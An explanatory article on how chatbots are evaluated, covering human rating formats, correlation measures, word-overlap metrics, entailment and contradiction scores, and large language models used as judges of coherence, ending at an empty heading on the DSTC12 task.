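# Evaluating dialogue systems: automatic metrics, human preference and learned preference models

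## How are chatbots evaluated, and how is a metric itself tested?

A dialogue system, or chatbot, is a program that converses with a person by replying to each message. Developers who change a chatbot want to know whether people would rather talk to the new version. They can ask people directly, but every round takes time and money. Researchers are therefore interested in automatic metrics, which are procedures that score a reply or a conversation without a human rater. These scores are useful only if they match human judgments, so researchers also evaluate the metrics themselves, which they call meta-evaluation.

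How hard a chatbot is to evaluate depends on what the conversation is for. A task-oriented system has an explicit goal, such as booking a table at a restaurant, and *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) notes that researchers generally measure its success by whether it completes the task. Open-domain dialogue is harder to evaluate because it has no fixed task and many different replies are acceptable at almost any point. According to the *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a metric for open-domain dialogue has to capture whether the conversation is engaging, interesting and coherent.

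A rater or metric can also score either a single reply, given the conversation so far (turn-level evaluation), or the whole conversation (dialogue-level evaluation). The two kinds of score can differ. For example, suppose a chatbot mentions its two dogs in one reply and says six replies later that it has never owned a pet. Both replies may deserve good scores and the conversation a poor one.

### How people rate chatbots

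The simplest form of human evaluation is a rating, usually from 1 to 5, for a reply or a conversation. The main alternative is a side-by-side comparison, in which the rater sees the output of two chatbots and picks one. With either method, the rater can be the person who chatted with the chatbot, which Finch and Choi call interactive evaluation, or an outsider who reads an excerpt, which is called static evaluation. The excerpt is typically a conversation between two people to which the chatbot adds only the final reply, so it doesn't show faults that build up over several turns.

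Static evaluation is cheaper than interactive evaluation. Of the 20 papers from 2018 onwards that Finch and Choi surveyed, 16 used static evaluation and two used interactive evaluation. The papers used 21 different names for the qualities they rated, 11 of which appeared in only one paper each. Even for fluency, the most common, different papers used scales of 0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10.

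Does the choice of format change the result? Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tried five formats on the same chatbots. Their reference point was BlenderBot, a model with 2.7 billion parameters that its developers had fine-tuned (trained further) on dialogue data. They set it against three close relatives: the same model without a minimum reply length, a much smaller version with 90 million parameters, and a model of equal size without the dialogue fine-tuning. They expected the full BlenderBot to be the better one each time, and read a higher win rate as the mark of a more sensitive format. These are its win rates on the question of overall preference:

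| Format | Against no minimum length | Against the smaller model | Against no dialogue fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Side by side, whole chats with a person | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Side by side, whole chats of each bot with itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| One bot at a time, every turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| One bot at a time, 1 to 5 at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

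No format was best in every comparison. Smith and colleagues suggest that a senseless reply is obvious to someone who sees it next to a sensible one during a conversation, which would explain the 93%. Differences in length are easy to notice when a rater compares two transcripts side by side, but hard to notice when the rater sees only one chatbot. Every format gave a nearly even result between the large and small models.

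The 93% needs some caution because it counts a conversation as won when BlenderBot took most of the turns after the first; the plain average over all turns was 80%. A sensitive format also isn't necessarily a correct one. If crowdworkers pick longer replies partly because they are longer, a format that makes length conspicuous will look sensitive for a doubtful reason. The single-chatbot ratings also drifted so much with the day of collection that the team had to run all four models at the same time to compare them. Interpreting a metric's agreement with people therefore requires knowing what the people did.

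### How researchers test a metric

Suppose four replies, A to D, have average human ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric gives them 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. The metric scores B above C, although people rated C higher. There are several ways to measure how well the metric agrees with the human ratings.

Pearson's correlation measures how close the two sets of scores come to a straight line. With x for the metric's scores, z for the human ratings and a bar for the mean, it is

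r = Σ(x − x̄)(z − z̄) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(z − z̄)²]

and here it comes to 0.83. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, and gives 0.80. Had the metric's scores been 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the order would be perfect and Spearman's value would be 1, while Pearson's would still be only 0.90, because the jump to 0.9 is off the line. Both run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of reply pairs that a metric puts in the same order as people did, regardless of how far apart the scores are. For example, four replies make six pairs, and a metric that orders five of them as people did has an accuracy of 5/6, or 83%. This is the natural measure when raters have chosen directly between two replies, since there are no ratings to correlate. To handle ties, *Ties Matter* (2023) proposes also counting a pair as correct when people score the two replies equally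 and the metric does too.

A metric can be tested on single replies or on whole chatbots. A system-level ranking averages each chatbot's scores over many conversations and then compares the averages. If three chatbots have human averages of 3.1, 3.6 and 4.2 and metric averages of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.52, the metric ranks the worst chatbot correctly but swaps the other two, so it orders two of the three pairs correctly. Averaging reduces random error, so a metric that is poor on single replies may still rank systems well. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a bonus for long replies.

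The choice among these measures can change how metrics rank. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied 12 combinations of correlation coefficient and score grouping to 32 metrics for generated text. On the summarisation data they used as a first check, no two combinations ranked the metrics identically, and the rankings differed more when the grouping differed. System-level measures were the weakest at telling metrics apart. One reason is that there are few systems to compare. The dialogue data in that study covered five systems, which make ten pairs, so system-level accuracy on that data can change only in steps of ten percentage points.

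### Why a correlation and an accuracy are on different scales

A metric that scores at random has a correlation of about 0 and a pairwise accuracy of about 50%. An accuracy of 65% therefore can't be compared directly with a correlation of 0.4, and which is the better result may depend on the type of correlation.

The one exact bridge runs through Kendall's tau, a third correlation coefficient, which takes the number of correctly ordered pairs, subtracts the wrongly ordered ones and divides by the total. In the example with four replies that is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, point out that pairwise accuracy is the same quantity after shifting and rescaling. Without ties,

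tau = 2 × accuracy − 1.

A tau of 0.4 means an accuracy of 70%, which is higher than 65%. Pearson's r has no fixed conversion to accuracy. If both sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, an r of 0.4 corresponds to a tau of about 0.26 and an accuracy of about 63%, which is lower than 65%.

Even with the right formula, the result depends on which replies are compared. A metric can raise its correlation with human ratings over a pool of replies from many conversations by separating a good answer in one conversation from a hopeless one in another. Accuracy at predicting human choices is usually measured on two replies to the same message, both of which may be decent. A metric can therefore correlate well over the pool and be near chance at picking the preferred reply.

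### How far people agree with one another

No metric can be expected to match raters who contradict each other, so researchers also report inter-annotator agreement. The raw percentage misleads when one label is common, and the usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Say two raters label 100 replies good or bad and agree on 80. If each calls half the replies good, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.6. If each calls 90 of them good, chance would give 82%, and the same 80 agreements give a kappa slightly below zero.

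Agreement can be very low when one rater took part in the conversation and the other only read it. Finch and Choi took 100 conversations from the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition for university chatbots, and compared each user's rating with an expert's rating of the transcript. Kappa was 0.13 on the five-point scale and 0.22 when they grouped the ratings into low and high. The evidence is weak because they used only one expert, but it fits their suspicion that an outsider cannot easily tell how a conversation felt to the person in it.

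### One message, many good replies

The earliest automatic metrics for dialogue came from machine translation and summarisation. They compare the chatbot's reply with a reference reply, usually what a person said at that point in a recorded conversation. This works acceptably in translation, because two good translations of a sentence share much of their wording. In conversation, the same message can have many good replies with little wording in common, which the literature calls the one-to-many problem.

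Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, give the example of an emergency call in which the caller wants to report a break-in. The operator might ask "When was this break-in?" or "Was anything stolen?", or say "I will send someone right away." All three are good replies, but they have almost no words in common.

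If the first reply is the reference, the others can be scored against it with BLEU-2, a version of the best-known word-overlap metric. BLEU-2 multiplies the share of a reply's single words that occur in the reference by the share of its two-word sequences that do, then takes the square root, with a penalty for replies that are too short. "Was anything stolen?" shares one word with the reference but no two-word sequence, so it scores 0. The promise to send someone also scores 0. The absurd reply "When was this film?" shares three of its four words and two of its three two-word sequences, so it scores 0.71.

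Gupta and colleagues found that BLEU-2, when used with a single reference reply, ranked human replies below those of three of the four chatbots they tested. They then had crowdworkers write four more references for each conversation and scored every candidate against the closest of the five. Human replies moved to first place, and the metric's Spearman correlation with human ratings rose from 0.03 to 0.21, a real gain but still a weak correlation. Adding more than about eight references helped little.

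### The 2016 result on word overlap

Dialogue researchers had been using these metrics for years when Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) compared them with human ratings in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*. They used casual exchanges from Twitter and technical help conversations from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus. From each source they took 20 conversations and five candidate replies to each, including one written by a person and one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the team excluded two who agreed too little with the rest.

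On Twitter, the Spearman correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.36, with BLEU-2 the highest. On Ubuntu, they ranged from −0.14 to 0.12, and none was statistically significant. Metrics that compare word embeddings, numerical vectors that place words of similar use close together, did no better. This makes sense because a question about stolen goods and a question about the time of the burglary differ in meaning as well as in wording. When the team split the human raters at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95, so the raters shared a standard that the metrics were missing.

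With samples of only 100 replies, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.2 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weak correlation on Ubuntu but was unlikely to miss one strong enough to be useful. The embedding metrics showed statistically significant differences between the better-known models and simple baselines on both datasets, but Liu and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the metrics measured quality. The chatbots of 2016 are obsolete, but the warning still applies to any new metric.

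### Are people a repeatable standard?

Testing a metric against human ratings assumes that a second group of raters would give similar ratings to the first. Organisers of dialogue competitions had sometimes discarded their live human ratings as unusable. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) set out to show that collecting ratings carefully solves much of this problem.

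In their procedure, a crowdworker chats with six chatbots, sending each at least ten messages, and after each conversation rates from 0 to 100 how far they agree with seven statements, such as that the chatbot stayed on topic. One of the six is a decoy that produces random replies with scrambled meaning. The team excludes workers who do not rate the decoy significantly below the others. It then standardises each remaining worker's scores, which removes the effect of harsh and lenient raters, and averages them for each chatbot.

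They ran the whole data collection twice on ten chatbots, keeping 173 of 249 workers the first time and 139 of 248 the second. The overall scores from the two runs correlated at r = 0.969, even though workers could choose any topic.

This figure is for averages over whole systems. Agreement between two individual workers was most often between 0.6 and 0.7. The ten chatbots also varied widely in quality, which makes a stable ranking easier to get. When the team tested every pair of chatbots for a significant difference, the two runs led to the same conclusion 84% of the time. Two closely matched systems might well change places in a repeat. Still, ratings from enough people who pass a fair check are steady enough to test a metric against. Whether a metric can then replace those people is a separate question with its own statistical tests.

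Ji and colleagues used their human scores to test automatic metrics. BLEU-4, which measures overlap with a reference reply in sequences of up to four words, correlated with the human scores at −0.883, so chatbots with more overlap were generally rated lower. The comparison covered only ten systems, and the BLEU scores came from a fixed test set while people judged live chats. But every other word-overlap metric they tried also correlated negatively. Metrics that need no reference reply did better, and the best correlated with the overall score at 0.59. Many such metrics already existed by then. Yeh and colleagues had compared 23 automatic metrics the year before, and according to Mehri and colleagues' summary of that comparison, a metric's performance depended largely on the dataset.

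## What does an entailment score measure, and why does it differ from preference?

An entailment score compares a chatbot's reply with the conversation before it, so it doesn't need a reference reply. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies the relationship between two pieces of text, called the premise and the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral otherwise. For example, "I have two dogs" entails "I own a pet", contradicts "I have never owned an animal" and is neutral towards "I work in a bank".

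When entailment is used to score dialogue, the conversation history is the premise and the new reply is the hypothesis. This is appealing because a sensible reply should fit what came before, and the scoring needs no reference replies or human ratings. But a reply that strictly follows from the history adds no new information, and people usually talk to add some.

### The Utterance Entailment score

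Lee, Lee and Gan (2022), in *Improving Contextual Coherence in Variational Personalized and Empathetic Dialogue Agents*, introduced a simple version, the Utterance Entailment (UE) score, to measure how coherent a chatbot's replies are. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model often used for classification, on SNLI, a collection of labelled sentence pairs derived from image captions. To score a reply Y after M earlier utterances x₁ to x_M, the model labels each pair separately and the score adds up the results:

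UE(X, Y) = Σ NLI(xᵢ, Y), for i = 1 to M

Here X is the conversation so far, and NLI is +1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −1 for contradiction. A chatbot's score is the average over its replies.

Suppose a user says "I adopted a dog last week", the chatbot answers "Congratulations!" and the user adds "She sleeps all day." These are the scores of four possible replies if the model applies the definitions correctly:

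| Reply | "I adopted a dog last week" | "Congratulations!" | "She sleeps all day" | UE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So you have a dog now." | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| "Has she claimed a spot on the sofa yet?" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "You have never had a dog." | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The restatement scores highest. Most people would probably like the question about the sofa best, but it asserts nothing that could follow from an earlier utterance, so it ties with "I don't know". Because the score is a sum, a reply that echoes something the user has said three times can score +3.

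The formula also doesn't account for who is speaking. If a user says "I adopted a dog last week" and the chatbot replies "I don't have a dog", the reply looks like a contradiction, even though the chatbot may be consistent about itself.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the UE score correlates positively with human judgment, but they didn't calculate a correlation. Four graduates compared replies from the team's two new models with replies from six older ones and picked the more coherent reply. The new models generally won less often against the older models with higher UE scores. Most of this pattern comes from a gap between the older models built on the language model GPT-2 and the recurrent networks that preceded them. On ConvAI2, a set of conversations in which two people get to know each other, the GPT-2 models scored 0.04 or more, while the recurrent networks all scored below 0.001.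 Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, separates the same two groups. The graduates judged only coherence, so the comparison doesn't show which chatbot people would prefer overall.

All the averages were close to zero, with a maximum of 0.13. This could mean either that the entailment model labelled nearly every pair neutral or that entailments and contradictions cancelled out. The best new model scored 0.09 on ConvAI2 against 0.04 for its closest baseline, a difference of one extra entailed utterance in every 20 replies.

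### Training the model on conversations

Image captions are an odd preparation for judging conversation. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment*, had already tried training NLI models on dialogue. They created 1.1 million pairs without asking anyone to label them, mostly from Persona-Chat, a dataset in which crowdworkers chat while playing assigned characters. The premise was the conversation so far, and the hypothesis depended on the label:

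- For entailment, they used the reply that the person actually gave next (about 218,000 training pairs).
- For contradiction, they strung together random words from the conversation into ungrammatical sentences, and added contradictory pairs from MultiNLI, a general NLI dataset (262,000).
- For neutral, they used random utterances from other conversations and generic replies such as "I don't know" (580,000).

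These labels have their usual names, but "entailment" now means something like "a plausible next turn", which is closer to what a dialogue metric needs to measure. The question about the sofa would count as entailment if a person had asked it at that point, while "I don't know" would be neutral. "Contradiction" now partly means scrambled text.

To test the models, Dziri and colleagues generated replies with four chatbots trained on Reddit threads and film subtitles. Five native English speakers rated 150 dialogues from each source on a four-point scale, and the majority rating served as the correct label. BERT matched that label 55.3% of the time on Reddit and 49.8% on the subtitles, compared with 33% for picking one of the three labels at random. These results are hard to judge because the researchers don't give the share of the most common label or explain how they converted four-point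 ratings into three labels. They also report correlations with human ratings as strong as −0.40, but for a separate metric that measures the distance in meaning between a reply and the preceding utterances.

People tended to give the highest ratings to replies that BERT labelled as entailment, but they rated the replies it labelled neutral lower than those it labelled contradictory. Dziri and colleagues explain that the models often labelled off-topic replies as neutral, and raters disliked these.

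A scale of +1, 0 and −1 puts neutral replies in the middle, which is a serious problem because people rated them lowest. A developer could raise the score by replacing every contradictory reply with "I don't know", which is neutral.

The finding shows that the three labels don't necessarily run from good to bad, so anyone who assigns them evenly spaced numbers needs to check the order against human ratings first. It doesn't show that people prefer contradictory replies to irrelevant ones. BERT learned the contradiction label partly from scrambled words, so some of the chatbot replies it labeled contradictory may not have contradicted anything.

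### Detecting contradictions

A contradiction label is easier to interpret than a neutral one, which covers both good and bad replies. A speaker who makes two incompatible claims has usually made a mistake, and self-contradiction helps predict how people rate a chatbot's quality. Detecting contradictions is the better-supported use of NLI in dialogue.

Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, built a dataset for this purpose, also from Persona-Chat. Crowdworkers reduced each sentence of a character description to a triple, such as (I, have_pet, dog), and the team matched utterances to the triples automatically. A pair of sentences with the same triple is labelled as entailment. Changing part of the triple, such as "short" to "tall" or three sisters to four, produces a contradiction. Contradiction is defined more loosely here than in logic. "I'm a lawyer"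 and "I'm a doctor" count as contradictory because the same character is unlikely to say both.

Their results also raise doubts about the UE score. A classifier called InferSent labelled 90% of the checked test pairs correctly after training on Dialogue NLI, but only 47% after training on SNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have given 35%. The BERT model behind the UE score is stronger than InferSent, so its accuracy may drop less, but it was also trained on SNLI, which is built from image captions.

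Welleck and colleagues then used an NLI model to improve a chatbot that chooses its reply from a list of candidates. They lowered a candidate's ranking if the model classified it as contradicting the chatbot's character description. People held 100 conversations with each version. After adjustment for harsh and lenient raters, the share of utterances that contradicted the character or an earlier utterance fell from 25% to 16%. The overall rating rose only from 2.21 to 2.38 out of 5, even though it measured how well the chatbot represented its character. That rise was smaller than the standard deviation of either figure, which was 0.26.

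Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, went beyond character descriptions. For their dataset, DECODE, crowdworkers continued existing conversations so that the last utterance contradicted something earlier, which produced 17,713 contradictory dialogues. The team merged entailment and neutral into a single "non-contradiction" label, since they only wanted to find inconsistencies. Their detector compares the latest utterance uₙ with each earlier utterance by the same speaker (the set S) and keeps the highest probability of contradiction:

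P(contradiction) = max f(uᵢ, uₙ), for uᵢ in S

where f is the model's output for one pair. This avoids two of the UE score's problems. The user's facts no longer count against the chatbot, and an echo of one utterance can't cancel out a contradiction of another. The drawback is that the detector misses contradictions that depend on the other speaker's words, for example when a pronoun refers to something the other person mentioned.

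The detector that compares pairs of utterances was right on 93.2% of the test dialogues written by people and 84.7% of a set of conversations with chatbots. Half of each set was contradictory. A version that read the whole history as one text scored 96.9% on the first set but 70.0% on the second. To find out why, Nie and colleagues removed the contradictions by deleting the earlier utterances that the last one contradicted. The pairwise detector still flagged 22% of these dialogues, and the whole-history version flagged about two thirds, so it had apparently learned what crowdworkers' contradictions look like without comparing them with the rest of the conversation.

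In ordinary use, contradictions are much rarer than in a balanced test. The team's raw conversations with chatbots contained 381 contradictions in 8,933 utterances, even though the team had told some workers to provoke them. The detector found 74% of these, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. With roughly 280 correct alarms and 900 false ones, its verdict on a single reply is not reliable. Its average score for each chatbot was more reliable, correlating at 0.81 with the rate of contradictions that people found. This is good agreement about how often chatbots contradict themselves, but that is only one part of what makes people like talking to them.

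Nie and colleagues also used the detector to choose among 40 candidate replies from BlenderBot. The share of replies that the detector flagged fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, while the share that people judged contradictory fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%. The first drop greatly overstates the improvement because they used the same detector to select the replies and to score them.

### Comparing raw scores with trained metrics

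*FineD-Eval* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2022) directly compares how informative entailment and contradiction are about human ratings. It uses FED, a set of 125 conversations, about two thirds of them with chatbots. Five people rated each conversation for several qualities. The paper's contradiction score is an average over neighbouring utterances, while its entailment score is an average over every pair of utterances in the conversation.

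They treat high entailment as a sign of dullness, the opposite of what the UE score assumes. Their example is the end of a phone call, when both speakers keep promising to talk later. The utterances largely repeat one another, so the entailment score is high, but the conversation has no depth.

They also trained three metrics, for coherence, likability and topic depth. They used automatic rules to sort conversations between people into better and worse examples, and trained a model to give the better one of each pair a higher score. For topic depth, the rule was low entailment. For likability, they used low contradiction and the number of utterances with positive emotion. For coherence, they compared original conversations with shuffled ones, and relevant answers to questions with irrelevant ones. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings. Since lower entailment and contradiction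 indicate better conversations here, the figures in the first two rows are best read as the strength of the relationship.

| Metric | Coherence | Likability | Topic depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw entailment score | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Raw contradiction score | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Trained for coherence | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Trained for likability | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Trained for topic depth | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

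The entailment score was barely correlated with coherence, the quality the UE score is supposed to measure. With only 125 conversations, a correlation of 0.12 can't be distinguished from zero. The contradiction score was much more strongly correlated with coherence, so an NLI model's information about coherence seems to come mainly from the contradictions it finds.

Each trained metric beat both raw scores at its own task. On topic depth, the trained metric reached 0.57 and the raw entailment score reached 0.35, even though the raw score was used to select the training examples. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training lets a model learn features of the whole conversation that the raw scores don't capture.

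The average of the three trained metrics correlated at 0.65 with people's overall impression, the rating closest to preference, while the best single metric reached 0.53. On 2,200 chatbot conversations from the DSTC9 competition, the same average correlated with overall impression at only 0.23. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower correlation to longer and noisier conversations, on which the raters also agreed less with one another.

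### Recent uses of NLI scores

Researchers still use NLI scores, especially to check whether a chatbot stays consistent with an assigned persona. *PICon* (2026) names NLI classifiers and LLM judges (large language models prompted to give ratings) as the two dominant methods. It points out that both check a chatbot's statements only against one another. A chatbot that repeats the same false claim about the world would pass.

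There is no standard way to turn the labels into a number. *Recent Trends in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (Chen, Nishida and colleagues, 2024), a survey of chatbots with personas, describes one score that gives neutral replies 0, halfway between entailment and contradiction, and another that gives them the same full mark as entailment. The underlying models also differ in their training data, so scores from two papers may not be comparable even if both are called consistency scores.

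Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *D-SMART*, score each turn as

(P(entailment) − P(contradiction) + 1) / 2

so a turn that is certainly neutral gets 0.5. They also report the share of turns that the NLI model labels as entailment. For GPT-4o, this was only 21%, although GPT-4, acting as the judge, gave its answers an average of 8.2 out of 10. Lei and colleagues argue that such overall grades can overlook contradictions. That may be true, but a low entailment rate isn't evidence of contradiction, and good answers often say something new.

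They also gave a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, a structured memory of the conversation but left out the component that helps it reason over that memory. The entailment rate rose from 32% to 41%, while the quality grade fell from 7.8 to 5.7. With both components, the entailment rate and the grade both rose, so the two measures don't always conflict. GPT-4 assigned the grades, so they are only indirect evidence about human preference.

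Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Eval4Sim*, abandon the assumption that a higher score is better. They evaluate simulated conversations between personas, giving each pair of consecutive turns 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. They combine the average with two contradiction rates into a naturalness score N, and compare it with the same score for human conversations:

similarity = 1 − |N(simulated) − N(human)| / N(human)

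This approach therefore penalises a simulator for scoring either above or below the human level. Several simulators differed from people because their conversations flowed too regularly, and Bao and colleagues conclude that high apparent coherence doesn't always mean human-like dialogue. The approach would penalise a chatbot that only restated the user's words. It still doesn't measure preference, since people might like a chatbot that talks differently from the crowdworkers in the reference data.

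Some apparent contradictions are also legitimate. If a user says that a meeting is on Tuesday and later corrects this to Thursday, a chatbot should switch to Thursday too. *SKG-Eval* (2026) tests whether a metric distinguishes such a correction from a real contradiction, although its whole diagnostic benchmark has only six conversations. The metric it proposes combines contradiction checks with measures of relevance and consistency with the conversation history.

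Other researchers have replaced the NLI classifier with a large language model. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does so because a pre-trained classifier may miss subtle contradictions. In *VISTA* (2025), GPT-5 reached an F1 score of 89 on 500 dialogues, half of them contradictory, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 67. F1 combines the share of flagged dialogues that are contradictory with the share of contradictory dialogues that are flagged. As with DECODE, a larger share of the flags would be wrong in ordinary conversations, where contradictions are less common.

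## What does a language model measure when asked to rate coherence?

Unlike an NLI model, which can only assign the labels it learned in training, a large language model can rate any quality a developer describes in words, including coherence itself. The developer puts the conversation and a question about it into a prompt, then uses the model's answer as the score. LLM judges can also choose between two replies, but in much of the research on dialogue they rate one reply or conversation at a time.

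When a language model is asked to rate coherence, its score may measure something else. The model might give a fluent, friendly conversation a high score without taking into account how the replies connect. Its scores could still correlate with human ratings, because fluent conversations are often coherent too.

### Two ways to get a score

The simpler method is to ask for a number. A prompt might read:

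> Below is a conversation between a person and a chatbot. How well does it hang together as a whole? Give a number from 1 (the replies have little to do with each other) to 5 (every reply fits what came before). Write only the number.

A model's coherence rating can vary from one run to the next, so researchers often ask several times and average the ratings. Averaging makes the score steadier but doesn't remove an error that recurs in every run. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays at least three times each. Repetition made the grades consistent, but on most of the essay sets they were still less accurate than a second trained human's.

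The alternative is to ask a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this conversation hang together?", and look at the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. Some of the probability goes to other words, so the score uses only the two that matter:

score = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.20, the score is 0.75. This method gives a finely graded score from a single run and works with models that don't reliably answer in the requested format. It requires access to the probabilities, which some companies don't provide. The score reflects how much more likely the model is to answer "Yes" than "No", which isn't quite the same as how coherent the conversation is. A conversation that is clearly adequate could score as high as an excellent one.

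### Thirty models on twelve datasets

In a large early test of LLM judges, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) compared 30 models on 12 datasets, six of single replies and six of whole conversations. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Google's Palm-2 for numerical ratings, and used yes-or-no probabilities for the 28 open models. The two commercial models did best on average, but because the scoring methods differed, the gap can't be attributed to the models alone.

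The team also tested GPT-4, which agreed with people better than the other models on most qualities. These are its Pearson correlations with human ratings:

| Whole conversations | Correlation | Single replies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.76 | Relevance | 0.70 |
| Overall quality | 0.74 | Overall quality | 0.68 |
| Engagingness | 0.69 | Understandability | 0.56 |
| Informativeness | 0.62 | Interestingness | 0.54 |
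| Diversity | 0.53 | Specificity | 0.34 |

The other models were also generally stronger on coherence and relevance than on diversity and interestingness. All the human ratings of whole conversations came from FED. On the same 125 conversations, the raw entailment score had correlated with coherence at 0.12 and FineD-Eval's trained coherence metric at 0.53. GPT-4 did considerably better without any training for the task, though the comparison is rough because those earlier figures were Spearman correlations.

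The other five conversation datasets lacked suitable human ratings, for example because only one person had rated each conversation or because the raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 supply the missing ratings, rating each item five times and averaging the scores. Their main results for whole conversations therefore mostly show how closely the 30 models agree with GPT-4.

They checked this substitution on FED by ranking the models twice, once by agreement with GPT-4 and once by agreement with people. The two rankings correlated at more than 0.85 for every quality except the specificity of single replies, where the correlation was 0.55. This supports using GPT-4's ratings to decide which model is the better judge, but not to estimate how closely a judge agrees with people. On specificity, ChatGPT's correlation was 0.58 when most of the ratings came from GPT-4 and 0.41 when all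 of them came from people. The 0.41 comes from a single dataset, which may explain part of the drop, but language models may also rate specificity more like one another than like people.

### One impression behind several scores

A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression influences the ratings of separate qualities. A teacher who likes an essay's argument, for example, may also mark its spelling generously. Researchers have known about this effect in human raters for a century.

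Zhang and colleagues found a sign of this in two of the models they tested. When Palm-2 and Tulu-13B, an open model, rated the FED conversations, each model's scores for different qualities were closely correlated, some pairs at more than 0.90. Some correlation is legitimate, since an incoherent conversation is rarely engaging. But ChatGPT's scores had a pattern closer to that of the human ratings, so the qualities could be distinguished in these conversations.

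Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They averaged each model's scores for the four specific qualities and compared the average with the model's direct rating of overall quality. For Chimera-13B, whose scores differed more from one another, the average had a correlation of 0.68 with the reference ratings of whole conversations, compared with 0.56 for the direct rating. For Tulu-13B, both correlations were 0.66, as we would expect if averaging added little because its four scores mostly reflected one impression.

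The prompt may contribute to the problem. Palm-2 had to rate all five qualities in one answer, so its first rating could influence the rest. But Tulu-13B answered a separate question about each quality, and its scores were still highly correlated. In Sunkavalli's essay study, separate questions halved the effect, and there was no credible evidence that the models showed more of it than trained human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments in its main tests to reduce the effect.

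A careful definition of coherence may not help much either. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of research on LLM judges, describes evidence that models often rely on their own interpretation of a quality instead of the definition in the prompt.

High agreement with human ratings doesn't show that a language model is measuring coherence. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) found very high correlations between human and LLM ratings, with no clear difference between the qualities rated, and concluded that the models closely replicate human judgment. The same result could occur if both the people and the models were mainly rating how likable the conversation was.

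### Tests with damaged conversations

Researchers can also damage a conversation and check whether the score falls. This needs no new human ratings, because the damaged version is worse by design. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the turns in some FED conversations and replaced turns in others. A model passed if it scored the original higher for coherence than the damaged version by more than a set margin.

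The table compares the pass rates with the same models' correlations with human coherence ratings on FED:

| Model | Correlation with people | Passes, shuffled turns | Passes, replaced turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-13B | 0.67 | 13.5% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 0.65 | 53.5% | 73% |
| Chimera-13B | 0.60 | 0% | 0% |
| Palm-2 | 0.58 | 44% | 49% |
| WizardLM-13B | 0.54 | 0% | 0% |

Tulu-13B had the highest correlation of the five but passed the test on fewer than one in seven shuffled conversations. Order is central to coherence, so its correlation probably came largely from other signs of quality. A model can easily get a high correlation this way on FED because the chatbot conversations differ from the human ones in many ways besides coherence.

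A model could rank the original dialogue above the shuffled one and still fail the test, because the margin for shuffled turns was 0.2. For example, a model whose yes-or-no score fell from 0.80 to 0.65 would fail. The 0% pass rates of Chimera-13B and WizardLM-13B therefore don't prove that these models ignored the order of the turns.

No model was good at detecting every kind of damage. When a conversation contained a self-contradiction, ChatGPT passed only 7.5% of the time and Tulu-13B 64.5%. But that test used the engagingness score, and a chatbot that contradicts itself can still be engaging. The low pass rate doesn't show that ChatGPT would have missed the contradiction if prompted to look for one.

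Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, asked ChatGPT about specific faults in 1,634 replies from real conversations with chatbots. The nine yes-or-no questions included whether a reply contradicted something the chatbot had said earlier. ChatGPT often did better than classifiers built to detect a single fault, but worse than human annotators.

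When the team asked ChatGPT to label every reply in a conversation at once, it often labelled only some of them, so the team presented one reply at a time. They also had to rewrite the instructions they had given to human annotators, and the examples meant to help those annotators made ChatGPT less accurate. A person and a model given the same text may rate different things.

### The DSTC12 rating task

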